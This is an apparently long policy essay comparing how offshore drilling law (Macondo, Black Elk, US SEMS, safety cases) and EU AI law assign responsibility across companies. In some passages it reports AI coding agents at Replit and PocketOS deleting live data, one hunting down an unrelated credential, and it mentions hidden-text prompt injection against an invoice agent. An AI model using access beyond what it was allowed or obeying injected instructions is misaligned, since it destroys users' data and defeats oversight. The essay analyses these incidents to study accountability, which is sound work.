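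HubSpot's Breeze is a typical workflow product. HubSpot provides the platform, OpenAI provides the model, and the business customer fills in templates to create an agent. The customer decides whether the agent's actions need approval. They do by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into the system but did not publish the methods or results.

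The index suggests a possible benefit of dividing the work like this, since a company that cannot see what its partners are doing may build stronger protections of its own. Railway's new delay works this way, because it protects the data no matter which agent sends the request or why.

### Moving the work without moving the responsibility

Hydari and Muzaffar separate the "interface boundary", where a user starts a task and software routes the work, from the "accountability boundary", where somebody reviews the result, keeps the evidence and answers for the result. They use this distinction to explain why a business can hand over a task and still be responsible for the result. Agents make it easy to move the interface boundary but not the accountability boundary.

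In their theory, whether a company can safely give up a piece of work depends on how much it costs to check that the result is correct and defensible, and on whether responsibility can pass to somebody else, by contract or under professional rules. If checking is cheap and responsibility can pass, they expect the work to become a component that any orchestrator can call, as with extracting text from documents. Otherwise, they expect one organisation to keep control of the review and evidence, as with the sign-off of an audit. Some jobs can be split, so a law firm might let an agent draft a document but keep control over what the firm files.

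PocketOS's work could be divided in the same way. An agent can write code that a developer checks later, but if it deletes storage, the data may be gone by the time anybody checks. The rental firms also relied on PocketOS for their bookings, whichever supplier had lost the data. On this reasoning, PocketOS should have approved deletions itself and kept its own independent backup. In practice it did neither, although it seems to have believed that its safety rules gave it control over deletions.

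Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples but do not study what companies do. The theory also assumes that a company knows how much checking the work needs, but Lemkin and Crane both learned something basic about their suppliers' systems only after losing data.

The problem becomes harder when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government, describe three situations:

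- *Singular governance.* One organisation governs all the agents, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. It can change any of them.
- *Federated governance.* Several organisations run agents in a shared marketplace or platform under agreed rules. None can control the whole, and their interests may conflict.
- *Open environments.* Agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority governs them.

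At each step, the organisation that runs the agent can put fewer of the useful controls in place alone. In a shared marketplace, it may need the other members to agree to a rule. On the open internet, it may depend on public infrastructure that no single company can build, such as a reliable way to identify agents. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is a small example. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site.

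The Australian report is useful for asking who is in a position to act, but it deals with failures between two or more agents. The incidents at Replit and PocketOS each involved only one. PocketOS might have thought it was the only organisation governing its agent, but Cursor and Railway held the most important controls. Counting only the agents can therefore make a system look simpler than it is, so it is also necessary to count the companies that can change what an agent can do.

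### Are these just ordinary software faults?

An experienced engineer might see nothing new in either incident. Testing on live data, leaving a powerful password in a file and storing backups beside the original data are old mistakes. A careless script could have sent Railway the same request, and Abdelwahab says the API would have treated it the same way. The fixes were also ordinary and included a second database, a delay and a clearer screen. On this view, the application builder is clearly responsible for what followed, because it chose the suppliers and gave the agent its access. This is close to Burgess's argument that responsibility lies downstream.

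The view has merit in the PocketOS case. The Daily WTF argues that because Railway's tokens allowed so much, PocketOS needed to guard them with particular care. On Railway's forum, replies to sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* also blamed the stray token, but asked for tokens with narrower powers too. PocketOS could have stored the token more safely and kept a recent copy of its data with another company. With that copy, it would have had a minor disruption instead of a lost weekend.

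The argument is less convincing for Replit. The service is meant for people who may not know how to write software, and Lemkin had no way to enforce the freeze. An expert might have asked whether the test and live databases were separate, but customers who have to know to ask such questions are left with a hazard they are poorly placed to control.

Even if the faults are old, agents probably make them more dangerous. A script does what its author wrote, so it is unlikely to use a forgotten token in an unrelated file, but PocketOS's agent went looking for a credential. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift. A weakness could therefore cause no trouble for years under scripts and careful engineers, then cause trouble within days of an agent's arrival, with nothing in the past record to warn of it.

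The larger difficulty is that a company can be answerable for a failure without being able to prevent it. PocketOS answered to its customers, and Crane spent that Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings, but PocketOS couldn't add a delay to Railway's API. The CSB's principle that risks belong with whoever creates or controls them would make the suppliers responsible for at least part of the prevention. Replit announced its main repairs within 72 hours and Railway changed its API within a week, so they were evidently able to do the work. Railway had already built the necessary barrier for customers who used its website. According to Crane, customers had also been asking Railway for more limited tokens for years.

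## Whom offshore law holds responsible

Like PocketOS, an oil company may have to answer for work that another company controls. Lawmakers can hold the oil company responsible for everything, hold each company responsible for what it controls, or do some of both. Britain, Australia, Norway and the United States have chosen differently, and in 2016 CSB compared how their laws would have applied to an accident like Macondo.

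### Four laws applied to Macondo

In Britain, each offshore installation has a duty holder, which is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig. If the Macondo well had been in the North Sea, Transocean would have been the duty holder, with overall control of the rig and responsibility for coordinating the safety work of every company on board. BP would still have been responsible for the well, because British law requires a well's operator to design, build and maintain it so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, nothing can escape unexpectedly, and so that the risks to people are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). BP would also have had to cooperate with Transocean so that the crew could carry out the plan safely.

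*Australia* divides responsibility in much the same way. The company with day-to-day control of a facility is responsible for its safety. (Australian law calls this company the "operator", which at Macondo would have been Transocean rather than BP.) The company that holds the rights to the oil and gas must write a plan for the well. The plan covers everything that could make the well leak or fail, and shows how the company has reduced those risks to ALARP.

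*Norway* uses the neutral term "responsible party" because several companies can be responsible at once. Each is responsible for the tasks it controls and can give instructions about. The operator must also make sure everyone working for it complies. Under these rules, Transocean would have needed its own safety management system and barriers, and BP would have been ultimately responsible if Transocean had failed to set them up.

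US law puts the duty for offshore safety on the company that holds the lease, or on the operator acting for it. The main safety management rule adopted since Macondo applies only to these companies.

| Country | Who would have answered for work on the rig | Who would have answered for the well | What the regulator would have received before drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Transocean | BP | A safety case, which the regulator must accept |
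| Australia | Transocean | BP | A safety case, which the regulator must accept, and a plan for the well |
| Norway | Transocean for its own work, BP for seeing that Transocean complied | BP, and each contractor for its own part | Nothing to accept, but management documents had to be ready for inspection |
| United States | BP | BP | An application for a drilling permit, but no full account of the major hazards |

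The crew would not necessarily have been safer under British law in the North Sea. Transocean's duty to coordinate and BP's duty to cooperate would have given both companies a reason to settle who should supply the expected reading for the pressure test, but neither duty explicitly includes that task. The law might have helped more at an earlier stage, when Transocean would have had to show the regulator how it controlled the risk of a blowout. An inspector could easily have challenged its 2004 assessment that a blowout was unlikely.

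The American approach is the simplest, but it leaves the duty with one company and much of the control with another. Contractors employ an estimated 80% of the people who drill and complete wells in US waters.

### What a safety case is, and what acceptance means

A safety case is a duty holder's written argument that it has its major hazards under control. Britain began requiring safety cases offshore after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

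The duty holder first identifies the major accidents that could happen on the installation. For each one, it assesses the likelihood and the possible harm, sets out the barriers and explains why it chose them. It then argues that it has reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and describes the safety management system that will keep the barriers working. Australia also requires the analysis to link each hazard to its controls and to the accident it could cause, and to list further improvements in order of priority.

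In Britain and Australia, the regulator reads the safety case before work begins. It can question the analysis and require the duty holder to add a missing barrier. Once the case is accepted, the duty holder must run the installation as the case describes. In Britain, the duty holder must also revise the case when its arrangements change and review it every five years. A rig with an accepted case can work anywhere in the country's waters, as long as the case covers the full range of hazards. The case is therefore fairly general, and the well's operator still has to supply details such as the right pressure for a test on a particular well.

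HSE accepts a safety case if it judges that the arrangements, carried out as described, are likely to comply with the law. According to its guidance, which CSB quotes, HSE "does not need to be satisfied that compliance will be achieved". Acceptance doesn't certify that the rig is safe or move any of the duty to the regulator. Inspectors still have to check whether the crew does what the document describes.

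Norway's regulator reviews companies' documents but does not formally accept them. It argues that acceptance could give the impression that the regulator has taken over responsibility for safety, and that its staff can do more good examining companies' activities than their paperwork. Presumably, though, this means it may not discover a poor analysis until drilling is under way.

Peter Wilkinson, an offshore safety expert, sees preparing a safety case as one of its main benefits, because the company has to look for hazards and review how it designed, built and runs the installation. If he is right, a company that copies an old safety case or pays a consultant to write one misses much of the benefit. The system also depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff to argue with companies about their own equipment.

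Several inquiries into Macondo recommended safety cases or something close to them. In May 2010, during the spill, the US Department of the Interior announced that it would require safety cases for floating drilling rigs. By 2016 it had not done so. The European Union adopted a version of the British system in 2013, for more than 1,000 offshore installations.

### The American rule and its contractor clause

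The United States instead required operators to have a safety management system. The offshore regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, had proposed this in 1991 but then left companies to follow a voluntary standard, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 75. In 2006 the regulator published a study of 310 incidents, in which 13 people had died. Most of the incidents involved problems with hazard analysis, management of change, equipment condition or operating procedures, all of which the standard covered.

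An industry group that included BP opposed making the standard compulsory. In a presentation at a workshop in September 2009, seven months before the Macondo well blew out, the group compared the proposal to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and "costly to recover from".

The regulator issued the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule in October 2010, which made the voluntary standard mandatory for operators. A 2013 extension added worker participation in safety management and rules on who may stop work and who decides when it can resume.

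SEMS does not require contractors to have a safety management system of their own. It covers them through a clause, 30 CFR 250.1914, that gives duties to the operator. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety in October 2011, explained the clause that month. According to BSEE's *Guidance on the Development, Implementation and Maintenance of a Safety and Environmental* (2011), the operator has to:

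- Record how it selects contractors, and evaluate their safety performance.
- Make sure that contractors have their own written safe work practices.
- Document an agreement with each contractor, before work starts, on the use of the contractor's safety policies and procedures.
- Document that contractors' workers have the knowledge and experience for their jobs.
- Evaluate their performance periodically.
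- Tell contractors about known hazards at the facility.

An operator could meet some of these duties easily. A signed letter was enough for the agreement on procedures. The operator could decide what "periodically" meant, although BSEE would check whether the interval was adequate. It could explain the hazards orally if it kept a record. Even BP and Transocean's bridging document would probably have passed. The guidance also sets no matching duty for contractors to tell operators about hazards, so it would not have required Transocean to tell BP of its worries about gas in the riser.

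CSB calls SEMS "activity-based", meaning that an operator can complete every required activity without reducing the risk. In its example from Macondo, the well had a kick on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, and the crew was slow to respond. During BP's investigation, Transocean found that the crew needed to get better at recognising hazards. But the investigation led only to technical recommendations, and neither company examined the Transocean systems that should have kept the crew alert. The investigation would still have complied with SEMS, because BP had already done what SEMS requires, which is to have investigation procedures, identify contributing factors and recommend changes.

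The rule's wording is part of the problem. SEMS requires operators to "manage" the hazards they identify, whereas the equivalent rule for onshore chemical plants requires companies to control them. SEMS also had no target such as ALARP, so the regulator had little basis for telling an operator that its precautions were too weak. In 2015 BSEE reported that all operators had complied after the first round of audits, but CSB thought BSEE's own audit findings pointed to a culture of doing the minimum.

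Drilling contractors shared some of these doubts. Their trade body, the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC), called SEMS "overly prescriptive" and urged BSEE to rewrite it around goals. BSEE has since moved a little in that direction. Its 2016 rule on well control, which also places the duty on the operator, requires engineering practices that "reduce risks to the lowest level practicable", a standard close to ALARP.

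CSB also points out that BP and Transocean already had safety management systems that would have satisfied SEMS. This is a serious criticism of the rule, but it weakens the case for the alternative too, since neither company followed its own ALARP policy at Macondo. A written goal does little unless somebody checks the work against it. The British system's advantage is that an outsider is supposed to do this before drilling starts.

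### Black Elk and the word "you"

BSEE also tried to hold contractors directly responsible. In October 2011 it cited Transocean and Halliburton, as well as BP, for violations at Macondo. Neither BSEE nor its predecessors had cited a contractor before. BSEE's director, Michael Bromwich, described the earlier policy of citing only operators as "a misguided act of administrative grace".

In August 2012 BSEE announced that it would cite contractors for "egregious" conduct. It would consider the type of violation, the harm, whether the contractor could have foreseen it, and how involved the contractor was. It would also cite the operator, so the operator could not avoid responsibility by blaming its contractor. The IADC objected that the policy created "a whole new area of ambiguity", and a congressional committee questioned whether BSEE had the authority.

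Three months later, an explosion killed three workers on a platform in the Gulf belonging to Black Elk Energy. Black Elk had stopped production so that contractors could carry out construction work, and it had divided that work among several companies:

- Grand Isle Shipyards supplied workers, including the crew that did the welding.
- Wood Group supplied other workers and the platform's "person in charge", and issued permits for welding.
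- Compass, an engineering firm, drew up the plans and hired an independent inspector, Don Moss, to coordinate the work on site.

During the job, a prefabricated section of pipe turned out to be missing. A Black Elk manager decided to have the crew rebuild it, which meant welding on pipework that ran within 20 feet of an oil tank. Wood Group issued a permit on 16 November 2012, and the explosion happened that morning. The parties dispute the cause.

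BSEE issued 41 citations to Black Elk and the three contractors. In 2015 federal prosecutors brought criminal charges, alleging among other things that contractors had knowingly broken the offshore welding rules by failing to inspect the area, make the contents of pipes and tanks safe, and get written permission. According to the law firm Katten, each of these welding counts carried up to ten years in prison. The trial court dismissed the welding counts because it found that the rules did not apply to contractors. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court with jurisdiction over most production platforms in the Gulf.

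The appeals court agreed with the trial court. Judge Edith Jones (2017), in *United States of America v. Don Moss*, started with the word "you", which the welding rules use throughout, as in "You may not begin welding until" certain conditions are met. The regulator had replaced "lessee" with "you" in a 1999 plain-English rewrite. The regulations define "you" as a leaseholder, an owner of operating rights, a designated operator or agent of the leaseholder, or the holder of certain rights of way and easements. Jones concluded that this list excludes contractors. During the rewrite, the regulator had rejected a suggestion to broaden the definition by including any person whom its decisions might harm.

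The government relied mainly on another regulation, 30 CFR 250.146(c). When a rule requires something of a leaseholder, this regulation makes "the person actually performing the activity" "jointly and severally responsible" along with the leaseholder and the operator. The contractors did the welding, so the government argued that they had to follow the welding rules.

Jones rejected this for two reasons. First, the regulation appears under the question "Who is responsible for fulfilling leasehold obligations?", so in context it deals with the duties of leaseholders and operators. Second, joint and several responsibility is a civil law idea, under which one party may have to pay for another's failure, but criminal guilt has to be individual. On this reading, the regulation keeps an operator responsible even when somebody else does the work.

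This is the less convincing part of the opinion, because it gives very little effect to the words about the person performing the activity. Jones supports it with the regulator's 1998 explanation, which emphasised that operators would be accountable for their contractors. But the same passage states that everyone working for an operator "must also comply with our regulations".

The argument from history is stronger. For more than 60 years the government had enforced these rules only against leaseholders, permit holders and operators, except for a contractor's guilty plea reported by a newspaper in 1988. When it published SEMS in 2010, the regulator wrote that it "does not regulate contractors; we regulate operators". At a workshop on the new rule, it told companies in capital letters that "you" did not include a contractor. The government replied that these statements concerned a different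 rule, but the court saw no important difference. It would be hard to justify imprisoning people for breaking rules when the regulator had appeared to say those rules did not apply to them.

The court left open whether the underlying statute, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, allows the government to regulate contractors. It thought there was "much to be said" for the contractors' view that the act does not, but assumed for the sake of argument that it does. BSEE could therefore try to write new rules that name contractors, as the government has already done for offshore renewable energy. Katten expected contractors to challenge any such rules in court.

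The court did not rule on civil citations either, though Jones wrote that the government's new position was "hardly entitled to deference" even in civil cases. A separate dispute raised that question directly. BSEE had cited a contractor, Island Operating, after two of its employees transferred chemicals improperly and caused a fire on an unmanned platform. An appeals board within the Department of the Interior upheld the citation in 2015, but a federal district court sided with the contractor in 2016. The government's appeal was still pending when the Fifth Circuit decided the Black Elk case.

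Grand Isle still faced charges of involuntary manslaughter, and all the defendants faced a charge of negligently polluting the Gulf. A contractor could therefore be prosecuted for killing someone, even though it could not be prosecuted for breaking the welding rules meant to prevent such deaths.

### What has changed since the ruling

BSEE still seems to hold its view of contractors. In February 2026 it proposed changes to its rules on blowout preventers and well control. A footnote to the proposal (Federal Register, 2026) says that the offshore rules generally apply to "you" and to "the person actually performing the activity", and then calls all of them "operators" for convenience. It may be unclear to a contractor whether that term includes it.

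The proposal would not change who is responsible. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure. They would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if it had appointed another organisation to collect them. They would keep independent inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting them. BSEE estimates that the industry would save about $434,000 over ten years, which is very little for an industry of this size. The main well control rule dates from 2016, and the government revised it in 2019 and 2023, according to the timeline in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

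A revision of SEMS could matter more. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* includes a plan to replace the 2004 edition of the industry standard with the 2019 edition, which has more on managing risk. The revision would also cover the cybersecurity of control systems and update the requirements for audits. The agenda does not mention giving contractors duties of their own.

Any new rule might also be temporary, because the Department of the Interior is proposing that all future offshore regulations under the act expire after five years unless it extends them. If BSEE wrote a rule naming contractors, it would have to defend the rule in court and then keep renewing it.

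In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the regulator, BSEE, with the bureau that manages offshore leasing (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The government had separated these functions after Macondo. People who investigated the old regulator have warned that the merger could harm safety oversight. The department says it will keep all existing protections and safety standards, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. In August the department proposed easing the safety requirements for Arctic drilling, its second attempt to do so under President Trump (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

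The CSB believes good oversight requires an independent regulator with enough money and expertise. Such a regulator would be especially important if the United States adopted safety cases, because inspectors would have to judge companies' arguments instead of checking off a list of documents.

### One answerable company or several?

The industry has a reasonable case for making one company answerable. The operator plans the whole well and hires the contractors, so it is the obvious company to make sure their work fits together. If it alone answers to the regulator, it can't claim that a contractor was supposed to deal with a hazard. Contractors also get their instructions from one company.

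Jones describes how contractors had come to rely on this arrangement. They did not have to charge more to cover the risk of penalties, and they had no way to insure against violations. They could follow the operator's directions without studying the regulations. They also had no incentive to protect themselves by intervening in other companies' work.

These points show why a sudden change would have been unfair, but they also support CSB's case. A contractor that has not studied the rules and has no incentive to intervene is poorly placed to catch an operator's mistake. On the Black Elk platform, the welding crew, the person in charge and the inspector could all have inspected the area that morning, and all of them worked for contractors.

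Drilling contractors have also shown that they can take on more responsibility. The IADC publishes its own guidelines for writing safety cases, and by CSB's count in 2016, ten countries, including Britain, Norway and Australia, required companies to use them. The industry's objection therefore seems stronger against BSEE's use of a policy document to reverse decades of practice than against giving contractors duties at all.

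Norway's approach keeps much of what the industry wants. Contractors are responsible for their own work, but the operator must still see that everyone complies. Two companies can therefore be responsible for the same failure, which is less tidy than having one duty holder but seems better than letting a company control a hazard without a legal duty to deal with it.

There is little evidence on which system prevents more accidents. CSB argues mainly from the content of the rules and from what went wrong at Macondo. But the National Commission that investigated the spill reported that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in US waters as for those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

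That large difference counts in favour of the European systems. However, the comparison covers deaths of all kinds, including those from personal safety hazards, so it shows much less about blowouts. It also predates SEMS. European countries differed from the United States in other ways, such as giving workers a formal role in safety through elected representatives and joint committees.

Safety cases have not removed the problems seen at Macondo. In 2008, HSE inspected five of Transocean's North Sea rigs because it was concerned about human and organisational factors. The unclear bridging documents that regulators found in 2012 and 2013 were also on North Sea rigs. Australia already required safety cases when its Montara well blew out in August 2009. Major blowouts are so rare that even decades of records might not be enough to separate the effect of the law from other differences between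 regions.

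## Whom AI law holds responsible

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among several companies, much as British and Norwegian offshore law does. But most of these duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which normally don't include paying suppliers' invoices. Product liability law fills part of the gap but doesn't cover stolen money. The United States has no comparable federal law, so state legislatures and courts are deciding who is responsible, one law or ruling at a time.

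### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between the company that provides a general-purpose AI model, the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that deploys the system. A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many different tasks. A system is the product that people use. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so both sets of rules apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two sets can apply to different companies, or to one company that makes both the model and the agent.

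If the small firm with the invoice agent sells it to hospitals in the EU, the firm is the system provider, each hospital is a deployer, and the company that trained the model is the model provider. The orchestrator's role is harder to determine.

Article 53 of the Act requires the model provider to give builders enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its provider allows, the format and maximum length of its inputs, what a builder needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results for particular attacks. If a provider found that its new version followed instructions in hidden text more often, it would arguably have to tell builders, because that is a limitation of the model, though a reluctant provider could dispute this.

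These duties apply whether or not the finished product is high-risk. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

A builder that trains the model further could become a model provider itself. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used for the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the builder would reach the threshold after another 10²⁴. Writing instructions for an agent and connecting it to a bank involves no training, and training a model on a few thousand sample invoices would use a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

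The guidelines do not bind the courts. Nannini and colleagues note that critics find the threshold both too broad and too narrow. A model's resistance to hidden instructions might weaken after only a little training, and its risks might not change even after a lot. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, raise a similar objection to the Act's other computing thresholds, because they expect computing power to become a worse guide to risk as small, specialised models improve.

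### How a customer can become a provider

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Its use in one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and access to essential services, can also make it high-risk. Nannini and colleagues put an invoice agent outside these categories unless it also judges creditworthiness. The same kind of software would be high-risk if it screened job applications. Selling the invoice agent to hospitals would not by itself make it high-risk.

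The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure suitable accuracy and security. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 25 deals with products that change hands or purpose. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a later party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

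- Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- Substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- Changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these could surprise a customer. If a hospital started using its invoice agent to decide which patients may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging their creditworthiness. The hospital would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, and the firm that built the agent would no longer count as that system's provider.

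Under the 2026 amendment, the builder would still have to supply adequate technical documentation, tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. These duties directly address stranded knowledge, but they do not apply if the builder has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

The exception is fair to a builder that sold a tool for invoices and never agreed to support decisions about patients. But it could leave the hospital with a provider's duties and without the builder's knowledge of the tool. The hospital's safest course would be to drop the plan, but it would know this only if someone there had read and understood the terms.

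### The written agreement and the missing contract

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or other part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

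*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) shows why this could be difficult. The hospital in the example has a contract with the builder but may not know who trained the model, and the model provider may not know that its model is being used to assess patients. An agent may also select and call an outside service, such as a search engine, while it works. The owner of that service can hardly sign an agreement about a connection it does not know exists. Many such services are free to use but not open-source, so the exemption would not cover them.

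Schnurr proposes following the existing contracts. The hospital would make an agreement with the builder, the builder would get what it needed from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator would get it from the model provider. This is much more practical than asking the hospital to find and negotiate with everyone. Its weakness, as Schnurr acknowledges, is that Article 25 barely covers agreements further up the chain, so the hospital would depend on promises between companies it may never have heard of.

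The provider of a high-risk system must keep its logs, but only those under the provider's control. If the agent reaches its model over the internet, the model's supplier controls some of the logs. After a bad decision, the hospital might know what the agent did but be unable to find out what happened inside the supplier's service.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses of their products, except where they knew about such a use and had accepted it. The concern is that suppliers facing vague or excessive demands might refuse to serve areas such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. That could well happen. But the proposal would also allow a supplier to avoid a duty by declining to learn about its customers' work. (Schnurr's paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, though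 the centre says its research is independent.)

### What the orchestrator counts as

The Act has no role called "orchestrator", so an orchestrator's duties depend on what it sells. If its platform includes a general-purpose model and customers can use the platform for many purposes, the platform is a "general-purpose AI system" and the orchestrator is a system provider. Schnurr's example of such a system is Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT. If the orchestrator sells only software that customers connect to a model of their choice, it looks more like a supplier of tools. Which category applies could depend on who signs the contract with the model provider.

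A general-purpose platform could also be high-risk without its owner intending it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An orchestrator that offered a template for screening job applicants could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service.

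Nannini and colleagues therefore see two sensible choices for a platform company. It can block high-risk uses by contract and in the software, or it can design the whole platform to meet the strictest rules likely to apply. If it does neither, a customer's decision may give it new duties.

In the ordinary invoice case, though, the orchestrator has few duties under the Act, and no duty to hold payments to unfamiliar accounts. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move towards the orchestration layer, because agents that work across many systems create risks of their own. They suggest a "traffic light" scheme that authorises tasks according to risk. For example, a routine payment to a known supplier might be green and a change of bank account red.

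This seems right for hazards like hidden text, though it would help less with judging whether an invoice is genuine, since the orchestrator doesn't know the hospital's suppliers.

### What remains when the product is not high-risk

If the invoice agent only pays invoices, nobody has to make the written agreement described in Article 25 or carry out the Act's risk management process. The model provider must still give the builder its documentation. If the agent writes to suppliers, the builder must make sure those suppliers can tell they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, however the product is classified.

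| Party | Role under the Act | Duties for the ordinary invoice agent | What high-risk status would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation for builders, plus testing and security for the most capable models | A written agreement to help the system provider |
| Orchestrator | System provider or supplier of tools | Few | A written agreement, or a provider's full duties |
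| Application builder | System provider | Mainly telling people that they are dealing with AI | Risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| Hospital | Deployer | Few | Following instructions, monitoring use and reporting serious incidents |

General EU product safety law also requires a system provider to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its product threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Fraud that empties hospitals' bank accounts could eventually affect patients, but an attempted theft would not obviously trigger this duty.

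Classifying the invoice agent as high-risk would not settle everything either. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* points out that the Act's list of attacks for system providers includes tampering with training data but does not specifically include prompt injection. This omission is probably a smaller problem than the classification, because a general duty to make a system secure should cover a well-known attack even if it isn't listed.

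### What the critics would change

Much of the Act relies on companies giving each other information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough for agents, because a model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises when a builder combines its model with tools and instructions. The PocketOS case supports this doubt, since better documentation of Claude would not have revealed the danger of the stray token.

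But they do not want to shift all responsibility to downstream builders. Some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better if the model provider builds them in once than if every builder has to add its own.

Meyers and colleagues distinguish between the time before a product goes on sale and the time after. Beforehand, they think it makes sense to name one company as mainly responsible, so that several companies do not repeat the same checks. Once people are using the product, everyone in the chain should have to share what the others need to prevent or limit harm. At present, providers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duties after release. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported this work or contributed to it.)

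Two other proposals would divide the duties according to what each company does. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) bases the division on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Reed and colleagues, whose research received Microsoft funding, look at each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under their scheme, the organisation that uses AI for a regulated activity would still be mainly responsible.

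Both proposals are close to the CSB's principle that whoever creates or controls a risk should manage it. Teichmann's "benefit" test goes further by giving a reason to burden a company that profits from a risky use even when it has less control. Under either proposal, the orchestrator of the invoice agent would probably have more duties than it does now. The drawback is that companies could argue for years over who had contributed what, whereas they at least know their duties in advance when the law assigns them by named role.

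The European Commission replies that its existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it planned to write guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the chain and on substantial modification. Some politicians go further and oppose any new rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the EU already has a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

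Nobody has seen the high-risk duties in operation, so some criticism may prove premature. But the duties will not apply to an ordinary invoice agent, so waiting for them will not help the hospital that uses one.

### Who pays when a product is defective

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, including AI and other software. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

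ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company counts as the manufacturer of an agent if it develops the agent or sells it under its own brand. No contract can take away the victim's claim. The directive also applies to the maker of a defective component. If a flaw in the model made an agent defective and the agent injured a patient, the patient could probably claim against both the model provider and the company whose name was on the agent. When several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies have to divide the cost among themselves.

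This arrangement suits a victim who cannot see inside the chain. The directive also gives claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, lets a court presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. The company can then try to prove otherwise. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that a manufacturer can remain liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. Many agents run on their suppliers' computers and change often, so liability for updates could matter more than liability for the product's condition on the day of sale.

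However, the directive compensates people for injury, psychological harm and the destruction of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover lost money, so the hospital could not use it to recover a stolen payment. Nor could PocketOS have used it to claim for its business database. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The hospital therefore has to rely mainly on its contracts and ordinary national law for the most likely harm from an invoice agent.

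Adoption is also uneven. A directive normally takes effect between private parties only through national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* counted three countries that had finished their legislation by about September 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more that had drafts. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. Until a country passes its law, people injured there will probably have to rely on the older rules.

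Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission to clarify when courts may presume that a product was defective or that a defect caused harm. The forum fears that countries will apply these presumptions differently and encourage lawsuits.

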